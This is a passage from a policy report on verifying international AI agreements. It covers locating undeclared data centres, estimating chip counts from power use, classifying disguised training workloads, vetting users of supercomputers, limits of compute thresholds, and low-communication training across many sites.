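Epoch therefore usually starts from a lead. After The New York Times mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked through images of one county, found large buildings near newly cleared land and matched them to an Amazon site in Indiana. They also search for air quality permits, which American operators normally need because backup diesel generators pollute the air. These permits give the number and capacity of the generators. The Federation doubts that analysts could reliably find even hyperscale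 sites without a lead, because the buildings can look too generic.

Epoch AI's database of frontier data centres began with 13 large American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that in November 2025 the database covered about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026 it covered 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and it now lists 96 sites. Epoch AI gives priority to large, recent data centres, so much of the remaining compute is probably at sites that nobody is hiding. An authority looking for a secret site would still have to distinguish it from these.

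To estimate a site's size, Epoch counts the cooling units, calculates how much heat they can remove and uses that to estimate how much power the computers use. About 80% of its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 MW usually uses between 71 and 140 MW. For Colossus 1, the calculation gave 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW. The method can fail badly if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch once calculated an implausible 1,500 MW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

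### Tests of automatic recognition

Recognising data centres automatically would make a wide search cheaper. Koopmanschap and Barten report one test in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how AI agreements could be enforced. A classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. There were only four of these, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW limit rests on this single analysis.

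The cooling equipment suggests why the smaller sites are harder to recognise:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

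Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bench CLS*, tested seven image models on free images of infrastructure around the world at 10-metre resolution. The best model's F1 score for data centres was 77.6%. F1 combines the share of real data centres the model found with the share of its identifications that were correct. Every image had a known piece of infrastructure at its centre, such as an airport or a solar farm. A real search would also cover millions of ordinary buildings, so it would produce more false alarms.

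Guthrie and colleagues also put all data centres in one class, so their result does not measure how well a model can tell a hall of AI chips from one that stores email. Telling them apart usually requires other evidence, such as a purchase record or a company statement.

### Heat

Thermal satellites measure the temperature of roofs, walls and cooling equipment. The sharpest commercial one, HotSat-2, went into orbit in March 2026 and has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. A warm roof is poor evidence of a data centre, because factories give off heat too, but thermal images can help show whether a known data centre is running. In *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, the monitoring company SynMax reports using them to judge that a 50 MW building had still not started operating months after its reported opening date.

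Water can hide almost all of an underwater data center's heat. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) concluded that satellites would probably not detect a working site by its warmth unless the water was shallow and calm. They expect analysts to have a better chance during construction, when the owner needs large pressure vessels and one of the world's few ships that can lay power cables.

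### Electricity use

Most businesses use much less electricity at night, but a data centre's use stays high around the clock. An authority that can obtain utility records could look for customers with this pattern. Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories have it too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,300 MW, and the largest use as much power as a major AI site.

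Large sites are also easier to find than small ones because there are fewer candidates to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount but still a manageable list. A site with 100 H100s draws about as much power as a medium-sized commercial customer, of which there are millions.

Grid records can also omit power that an operator generates itself. In April 2025 an aerial survey counted 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, where the owner had sought permission for only 15. Turbines are large and hot, so they make a site easier to see from above.

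### From megawatts to chips

A site with a 100 MW supply could run about 143,000 H100s at 700 watts each, or 100,000 B200s at 1,000 watts each, if all the power went to the chips. But the rest of each server and the network also need power. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 150 MW in total, or 1,500 watts per chip. Epoch's ratio of total power to chip power for a current Nvidia system is 1.74, which would mean 1,740 watts per B200.

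Cooling and other building equipment add another 20% to 50%. But because equipment is sometimes idle, average power use understates a site's capacity. Data centres use only 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so a site whose meter averages 100 MW may have equipment for 125 to 167 MW.

| Assumption | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 MW goes to the chips | 143,000 | 100,000 |
| Servers and network share it | 67,000 | 57,000 |
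| Cooling and the building share it too | 44,000 to 56,000 | 38,000 to 48,000 |
| 100 MW is the average use, not the capacity | 56,000 to 93,000 | 48,000 to 80,000 |

An official who knew the site's average use but not which of the two chips it had could only place the number of chips between 48,000 and 93,000. Power is an equally rough guide to computing speed. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most power for computers in Epoch's database, at 1,037 MW, but its 818,000 H100-equivalents are fewer than the 1.1 million at Colossus 2, which has 946 MW.

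Given these ranges, Malaysia could learn little by comparing chip imports with electricity use. Suppose an operator has imported 80,000 B200s and its site uses 100 MW on average. Those figures fit equally well whether the operator keeps all the chips in an efficient building and often leaves them idle, or has sent 32,000 abroad and uses the other 48,000 more heavily in a less efficient building.

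The comparison would still catch a large mismatch, such as 80,000 declared chips at a site that uses 10 MW. Even then, officials would have to rule out an innocent delay, since Tom's Hardware notes that operators may install chips long after importing them. Officials could narrow the range by asking for the chip models, server designs and cooling data. But 1,000 missing B200s would change average power use by only 1 or 2 MW, so officials would have to count the chips to detect the shortfall.

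### Purchase and financial records

Data centres cost so much to build that they leave some financial records. Epoch estimates a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computer power, or about $380 million for a 10 MW site. A buyer spending that much may need lenders and insurers, and several suppliers will know about the order. At the same rate, a 1 MW site costs about $38 million, which a medium-sized company could pass off as an ordinary investment.

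The records are most useful when combined. A bank's loan filing first drew attention to the Shanghai rack, and prosecutors in the Supermicro case compared a company's orders with the space it had for servers. *AML for AI as a Verification Mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes doing this systematically, as banks combine scattered facts to detect money laundering. It describes a tool that the author's acquaintances in Ukraine built to search the government's procurement website and estimate the country's computing capacity. Such a search would miss purchases by private companies and secret government programmes.

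Financial records often identify an owner without giving a location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that about a million chips would still have no known owner.

### Insiders and rewards

An electrician or engineer may know about a site that cannot be identified from satellite images. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would pay people who report illegal chip exports. The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026, and it was still before the House of Representatives on 11 June, according to Whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026).

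According to the news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a person whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10% to 30% of the fine collected. BIS would have to open a secure reporting platform within 120 days of the bill becoming law and begin investigating a credible report within 60 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff for lawful reports. PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* explains that under the House version, people who are not US citizens would also qualify for a reward, but the fine would have to exceed $1 million.

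An informant would receive $20 million to $60 million from a $200 million fine, which could tempt an employee of a smuggling company to come forward. The reward would do much less to expose a foreign government's secret laboratory, because the United States is unlikely to collect a fine from that government. Informants already have other options, including a Justice Department pilot programme that covers export violations, according to National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*.

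An operation with many sites usually needs more staff, any of whom could report it. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 50 people at one large site know, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. If the owner instead divides the work among ten sites with 20 such people each, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%.

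The real increase would be smaller, because an owner can choose loyal staff, and a technician who thinks the site is an ordinary data centre has no reason to report it. The calculation also applies only to a single operation. If ten unrelated groups each have one small site, a report about one of them does not expose the other nine.

### Combining weak sources

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a violator who defeats one may still be caught by another:

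- security features built into AI chips;
- devices that record the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

The first three layers rely on hardware, much of which still needs development and testing. Devices attached to chips also cannot help at a site that inspectors have not found. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, although Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. The researchers treat satellite images and public records as less robust supplements to the six layers. Their proposal covers uses of thousands of chips over several months, so it is not designed to find small clusters.

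Several weak sources can together give a much better chance of detecting a site than any one of them alone, provided they fail for unrelated reasons. If three such sources each have a 40% chance of detecting a site, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. But if all three miss small sites, combining them doesn't help find those sites. Satellite images and electricity records have this problem, since both depend on the site's size. Either is better combined with an informant or a loan document than with the other.

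More sources also produce more false alarms. If an authority checks 20,000 lawful data centres and each of the three sources wrongly flags 1% of them, about 600 sites would get at least one flag, but only about six would get two or more. Investigating only sites with two or more flags would greatly reduce the authority's work, but it would also lower the chance of catching the secret site from 78% to 35%.

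*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another LessWrong post, argues for layers of detection because a single failure to stay hidden can expose a violator. It also notes that a violator may be able to explain away an anomaly as a malfunction. An authority therefore needs some way to follow up, such as questioning the owner or visiting the site.

### Sites that remain hard to find

Sites below about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, remain hard to find from outside. To find sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents or fewer, an authority would mostly depend on purchase records, informants and luck. A 1,000-chip cluster in this range could train a model like AlphaFold 2.

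Deliberate concealment allows larger sites to go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Teague and colleagues think an underground site or a disguised industrial building is more likely than a site on the seabed, partly because large clusters need constant repairs. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days.

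About a million chips have no known owner, enough for 1,000 clusters of 1,000 chips. Most may be in ordinary use at companies that nobody has studied, but satellite images could not confirm this.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. Developers are also learning to make distant sites work together, which reduces the need for a large, conspicuous one. If an authority could account for every new chip, it would have to search only for those sold earlier. Those older chips would gradually become too slow for training leading AI models but could still do smaller weapons-relevant jobs until they broke down.

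## Telling weapons-relevant work from ordinary work

An authority that has found a data centre and counted its chips still has to learn what the chips are doing. An operator can often recognise the type of job without reading the customer's data. The job's purpose is much harder to determine, because a civilian and a military customer may run the same program.

### What an operator can measure

| Signal | Source | What it can suggest |
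|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours | Billing records | The size of the job |
| Traffic between chips | Network equipment | Training on many chips, which constantly exchange results |
| Memory in use | Sensors built into the chip | Whether the job keeps a large model in memory |
| Power pattern | Built-in sensors or an outside probe | The repeated cycle of training |
| Numerical precision | Counters inside the chip | Physics if the numbers have 64 bits, AI if they have 16 or 8 |

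Ansari notes that a site's total power use cannot show whether it is running AI training, climate simulation, molecular modelling or financial calculations. The pattern of power use over a few seconds is more informative, because training repeats the same cycle thousands of times. In each cycle, the model makes predictions from a batch of data, and the software calculates how to correct the model's internal numbers and then updates them.

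Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that calculating the corrections takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the predictions. Training on a piece of text therefore needs roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it. The chips in a large training run also go through these steps together, so their power use peaks at the same time. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of the rated power to spare, compared with 21% for inference.

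Detailed counters can reveal more, but reading them can slow the job down. Rahman and Tajdari describe an earlier system that identified different kinds of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy. No commercial cloud could run that system continuously, because it added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

### How well classifiers recognise a job

A workload classifier is software that learns from labelled examples to recognise types of job. Classifiers had identified AI training with 95% accuracy in data from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Ansari observed in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested them on disguised work.

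Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later. They ran 162 different jobs a total of 1,404 times on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200. Once a second they read nine built-in measurements, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. When they tested it on a chip model missing from its examples, it classified undisguised jobs with at least 99% accuracy.

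The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training jobs and improving the classifier. It was right 95.2% of the time on average against kinds of disguise it had not seen before. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% when the person hiding the work had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Disguised training on several chips was easier to catch, at 99.6% or better, because the traffic between chips gave extra clues. The largest of these tests used eight chips, so they are weaker evidence about a cluster of thousands.

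The measurements pass through software on the monitored machine. A cloud company can trust them when it checks a tenant who doesn't control that software, but a regulator checking the cloud company cannot, because the company could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari say their results would hold against an operator only if the chips had tamper-resistant sensors and signed their reports.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The classifier detected at least 99% of training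 under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, it detected 48% to 88%, which rose to at least 98% after they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when a model updates.

There is good evidence that hiding training is costly, but it comes from a single chip. An inspector would also need physical access to every monitored machine, which is easier to arrange with five hyperscalers than with thousands of small owners.

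Measuring the amount of hidden work is harder than recognising its type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that in the worst case an inspector with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work larger than an A100's whole capacity for the declared kind of work. The amount that could not be ruled out fell to about 6% of that capacity when the inspector could re-run the declared work and impose tight restrictions.

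Scientific programs have recognisable power patterns too. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) put one sensor on a rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California and used it to identify particular programs. Up to 97% of their identifications were correct. They did not test programs that someone had tried to disguise.

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms on a busy cloud. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled 3.1% of non-training work as training, so a company with 100,000 non-training jobs a month could get about 3,100 false alarms, though watching each job for longer might remove some. Even a correct alarm does not prove wrongdoing, since training a model is usually legal. Classification is most useful for checking a customer's account of its work. If a customer says it is running a public chatbot but the chips appear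 to be training a model, the operator has a reason to ask why.

### The same program for different purposes

A computing job's type can reveal little about whether the job is weapons-related, as a purchase of two American supercomputers shows. One machine, Trinity, was for the three nuclear weapons laboratories, and the other, NERSC-8, was for NERSC, a civilian science centre. NERSC (2013) published a single set of eight small test programs to represent the expected work of both machines, covering subjects such as plasma physics and the movement of particles through matter.

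Copos and Peisert used four of these programs in their experiment. Their sensor could help an operator recognise one of them, but the power pattern would not show whether a weapons laboratory or a university was running it.

AI has the same problem. If an insurer and an army trained the same model to recognise damaged buildings in satellite pictures, the signals from the chips would not distinguish the two projects. They would differ in the pictures they used and in what they did with the results.

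### Ways to learn the purpose

The easiest method is to ask customers what they will use the computing power for. The customer checks Ansari describes would record this stated purpose as well as the customer's identity. This helps an operator refuse forbidden work when the customer is honest, but a false statement may be hard to disprove, as in the 1990s, when Silicon Graphics understood that its machines for a Russian weapons laboratory were for environmental research.

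An operator can also check whether the customer is running the programs it declared. File names are unreliable because users choose them. In *SIREN*, Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025) instead recorded fingerprints of program files on LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland. Similar files have similar fingerprints, so the operator can recognise a new version of a known program without keeping a copy of the program. The trial covered 13,448 jobs by 12 volunteers, who had no obvious reason to hide what they were running.

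Copos and Peisert report that 10 to 50 programs make up 60% to 80% of the workload at many scientific computing centres, so recognising those programs could cover much of a centre's work. Recognising a program would still not show what it was being used for.

An expert who reads the code and input files might see that a simulation describes a car instead of a missile. But these audits take skilled people and expose trade secrets, and Copos and Peisert note that automatic analysis of code is usually incomplete. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to code to collect labelled examples for a classifier. Inspectors could also re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, to check that the results match.

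Cryptographic attestation lets an operator prove which program ran without revealing the data. A typical scheme works as follows:

1. The operator and the inspector agree on a program. The inspector calculates its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the program.
2. The operator loads the program into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine that other software cannot read.
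3. The hardware calculates the hash of the loaded program and signs it with a private key.
4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the two hashes.

Recent Nvidia chips offer such protected environments, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes supplementing attestation with timing and memory measurements that do not depend on trusted hardware.

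Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the data, that a calculation followed the agreed rules. Some versions are weak. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which a "hollow" model passed a proof of inference using little computation.

Attestation also does not show what a dual-use program was used for. Suppose a university and an inspector agree on an airflow program. The signed hash proves that the program ran, but the hidden input could describe a car or a missile. They could agree on a second program to check the input, but someone would then have to define a forbidden shape precisely enough for software to recognise it.

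Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine sensitive material and report only its conclusion. Such a system could eventually judge the purpose of the work without exposing the data to human inspectors. Both governments would need to trust the system's judgement and the computer it ran on.

### Vetting at shared supercomputers

Operators of research supercomputers already ask users what they intend to do. According to Copos and Peisert, applicants to open American centres normally go through a formal process and list the programs they expect to use. Closed centres mostly serve employees whom they have vetted much more thoroughly.

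The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), a US government centre in Tennessee, has some of the most explicit rules. Its *Computing Policy* limits users to their approved project and bans them from designing or developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Staff may monitor everything on the system and read users' files without notice. An export-control office must approve certain restricted programs before anyone runs them.

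An undated version of the policy also excludes applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, but not from China or Russia. OLCF's *PI Agreement* (2024) requires project leaders to report their achievements regularly and all participants to reapply every year. The *Appropriate Use Policy* of NLR, another US government laboratory, has a similar ban that also covers radiological weapons.

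These bans are partly about secrecy. OLCF lists weapons design under prohibited data, next to classified information, because its machines are for open research. The US government does its own weapons work on separate computers such as Trinity. The rules also make the project leader responsible for knowing whether the work produces forbidden data, so the first check depends on the leader's own honesty and knowledge.

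In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys supercomputers and allocates part of their time. Organisations in the European Union and associated countries can use them for research with openly available results, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. Users must submit a report afterwards. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals* says that a committee of scientists and engineers ranks regular proposals by scientific and technical excellence. Their expertise could help them notice an implausible project, although they are not looking for weapons work.

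EuroHPC's access page has no weapons ban like Oak Ridge's, although each call has its own conditions. *EuroHPC Projects*, from the Italian computing centre Cineca, says that access is limited to research and development and that individual centres may restrict who can apply. EuroHPC allocates only 35% to 50% of the time on the systems covered by its access page, so more than one body can decide who uses a single supercomputer.

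European policy is also becoming less strictly civilian. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, requires its projects to focus exclusively on civil applications. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) made a limited exception for some dual-use and defence companies. It also describes planned AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, as infrastructure for defence as well as science. Reviewers at such a site would have to distinguish permitted defence work from forbidden weapons work, because finding a military computing job would not be enough to establish a breach.

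Project review is practical at research centres because they have few users. LUMI has about 200 active users a month, so its staff can get to know most projects. A large cloud company cannot have scientists review every customer's job, and many customers would refuse to publish their results. Review sometimes fails even at research centres. In 2014, researchers were caught using an American scientific supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency.

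### Size as a proxy for danger

Authorities cannot examine every computing job closely, so many proposals begin with the largest training runs. The case for a compute threshold is strongest for general-purpose AI models. The amount of compute used in training is easier to measure than a model's danger, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Few companies can afford the largest runs, so a threshold does not affect most computing.

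Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that training is the best stage to intervene. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once the model was trained, other governments could not confirm that its owner had deleted every copy. A training threshold would therefore let authorities act while the project still needed a large cluster.

Barnett also says this works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are safe. But Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly.

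Better algorithms steadily weaken a fixed threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP today, which would take 758 H100s just over a year at 40% of their peak speed. The same chips could train an equally capable model much faster after two years of progress:

| Annual reduction in compute needed | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) | Time on 758 H100s |
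|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | About 6 weeks |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²¹ | Under 3 hours |

The range is so wide that nobody can be confident a threshold set now will still fit in two years. An authority could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more ordinary research.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer each time it runs, which a threshold based only on training does not count. Barnett replies that a dangerous use that needed a great deal of this computing might still require a large cluster that authorities already monitored.

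Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a more serious problem because the user doesn't have to train anything. Barnett puts the largest at about 1 terabyte. A server's eight H200 chips have 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, just enough to hold such a model. That server has about 1% of the computing capacity that triggers the American remote-access rule.

Small specialised models such as AlphaFold 2 weaken the connection further, and physics simulation falls outside a training threshold altogether.

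A high threshold is still a sensible way to choose which developers of general-purpose AI to question first. But work below the threshold can be harmful, especially when the concern is weapons.

### Where other controls matter more

Compute monitoring is most likely to notice work that needs many chips for a long time. Smaller jobs need controls on something else:

| Work | What compute monitoring might notice | Controls that address the rest |
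|---|---|---|
| Training a leading general-purpose model | A large cluster busy for weeks | Tests of the model before release |
| Large physics simulations | The type of program, on a declared machine | Project review, and controls on software, test data and nuclear material |
| Training a small biological model | Very little | Controls on sensitive data, laboratory materials and expert help |
| Running a downloaded model | Almost nothing | A decision about its safety before anyone publishes it |
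| Searching for software flaws | Perhaps an unusually large number of model runs | Limits on who can use the most capable models, and faster repairs |
| Guiding a drone | Perhaps the original training | Controls on drones and their components |

A company that runs a model for its customers is better placed to recognize weapons-relevant work than the owner of the chips, because it can examine the requests. It can refuse someone who asks for help with a biological weapon, even if the answer would take only a few seconds of computing. It loses that ability when the customer can download the model.

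Software controls can also restrict weapons-relevant simulation on computers of any size. Los Alamos National Laboratory offers suppliers the source code of three weapons-laboratory simulation programs for testing new supercomputers, but the suppliers must comply with export-control law and sign licence agreements.

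## Training one model across many sites

Rules that require large data centres to register are based on the assumption that a large training run needs one. Until recently it did, because the chips had to be close together to exchange results often enough. Newer methods let chips exchange results far less often, and developers have used them to train a single model at several sites, sometimes over ordinary internet connections.

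Kryś and colleagues distinguish two practices that policy writers often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google did with Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, many parties contribute machines and no central body coordinates them. An authority can contact the company in charge of a distributed run, but a decentralised run may have no such company, only dozens of contributors in different countries.

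Large companies are interested in distributed training mainly because they are short of electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that the biggest clusters are outgrowing the power, cooling and space of single sites, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join data centres in different regions. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

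### How the sites share the work

The usual way to divide a training run is data-parallel training. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, works through a different batch of data, and calculates how to change the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to predict that batch better. The groups then average their changes, and every copy applies the average before the next step begins. A run can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and at each step all the groups must wait for the slowest one.

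Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method that needs much less contact between the groups. DiLoCo stands for "distributed low-communication", and the work comes from Google DeepMind. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
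4. The sites average these changes. If θ is the shared model at the start and θᵢ is site i's copy after H steps, the average over k sites is Δ = (1/k) Σ(θ − θᵢ).
5. A second calculation uses Δ to update the shared model. It also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, so the model keeps moving in directions that the sites have repeatedly agreed on.
6. Every site receives the updated model and starts the next round.

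The sites exchange data once every H steps instead of at every step, so traffic falls by a factor of about H. Take a model with 10 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each. One exchange means sending 20 gigabytes. If the run has 100,000 steps of 10 seconds each, every site sends the following amounts:

| | Ordinary data-parallel training | DiLoCo with H = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exchanges | 100,000 | 200 |
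| Total data sent | 2,000 terabytes | 4 terabytes |
| Average connection speed needed | 16 gigabits a second | 32 megabits a second |

One exchange takes 160 seconds over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. In ordinary training, the chips would compute for 10 seconds and then wait for 160. With DiLoCo, they would compute for 83 minutes between exchanges, so they would be idle about 3% of the time.

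In the 2023 experiments, averaging the copies did little harm to the model, even though they could drift apart while training alone. With eight sites and H = 500, the model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computing. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Raising H from 50 to 1,000 made perplexity only 2.9% worse. But these models were very small, with at most 400 million parameters.

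### The main runs

INTELLECT-1, from the startup Prime Intellect, was an early test of the method at a larger scale. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compare it in *Covenant-72B* with their own run, the largest of its kind by total FLOP. Google used its own data centres for its most recent field test.

| Run | Parameters | Participants or sites | Total FLOP | Time spent computing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
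| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 approved groups of machines | 6 × 10²² | 82.1% | 32.7% on the MMLU test |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | Up to 20 at a time, at least 70 in all | 4.8 × 10²³ | 94.5% | 67.1% on the MMLU test |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | Four regions of the United States | – | 88% in a separate simulation | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation |

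MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, so INTELLECT-1 had learned little of what it tests. Meta's Llama-2-7B, a smaller model trained in the ordinary way on twice as much text, scored 41.7%. Covenant-72B did much better, slightly beating Llama-2-70B (65.6%) on MMLU even though Llama-2-70B was trained on nearly twice as much text. It did somewhat worse than Llama-2-70B on tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues caution that the training data differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training over the internet. Llama 2 was also almost three years old by then.

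Covenant-72B's participants spent less time waiting because they compressed what they sent. Each sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits, and saved the remainder to add to the next round. This made each exchange at least 146 times smaller. Since the participants also exchanged data only every 30 steps, total traffic fell by a factor of more than 4,000.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) also removed the original method's requirement that every site finish its H steps before any could continue. Instead, a central synchroniser combines the changes from whichever sites have reported, and the others catch up later. They simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year, so one failed somewhere every 26 seconds. Eight decoupled groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared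 with 58% for a conventional system that could drop failed chips and carry on. Models with up to 9 billion parameters trained with the new method performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes a field test in which four regions needed connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Data centres can often get that from existing lines.

Two other projects claim records of a different kind. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile. It bases its record claim on the parameter count, which does not show how much training the model received. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of the approach, reports that Pluralis, a startup, ran a model with 8 billion parameters on thousands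 of assorted GPUs in June 2026, some of them in gaming computers. Pluralis splits the model among machines, so none has to hold all of it.

Scattered machines may be better suited to the later stage of training, in which a model attempts problems and improves from the scores it receives. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which machines can do separately using a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the cause is unclear. The company trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

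### The distance from the frontier

Decentralised runs are still very small compared with those of the leading companies. Covenant-72B used about a forty-fourth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, a model from 2023. The 758 H100s that the US remote-access rule permits could have done as much computing as the Covenant-72B run in about 18 days. If 20 participants each had eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, the expected minimum, they together had about 360 H100-equivalents, which would have been below the 758-H100 limit even in a single building.

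Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest decentralised training runs were about a thousandth the size of the largest conventional ones. Decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training had grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, after the end of the decade. Epoch also doubts that decentralised projects can gather as much computing power as the leading companies by then.

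Epoch looked at the computing resources that volunteers and Bitcoin miners have assembled before, and concluded that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers for protein research, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4 needed. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI data centre of around a gigawatt. At 20-fold growth a year, a network would reach even the 3,000-fold limit in under three years.

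The latest evidence suggests slower progress. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose report appeared about 15 months earlier. Over that time, compute would have grown 42-fold at a rate of 20-fold a year, or about 7.5-fold at a rate of fivefold a year. These two runs suggest that decentralised training has roughly kept pace with the frontier without gaining on it. However, two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and a single well-funded project could change it.

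Adding sites also reduces the model's quality. Epoch estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern held up to 10,000 sites, a developer would need about six times as much compute as in one data centre to train an equally good model. Nobody has tested this near that scale.

### What supporters hope to gain

Supporters of decentralised training want people outside a few rich companies to be able to build advanced AI. Thousands of owners could pool their machines to train a model that no single company controlled, then share the result. Kryś and colleagues take seriously the idea that this could protect against concentrated economic and political power. They also see a possible advantage for training on private data. Hospitals in several countries could train a medical model together, each on its own patients'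 records, and exchange only changes to the model.

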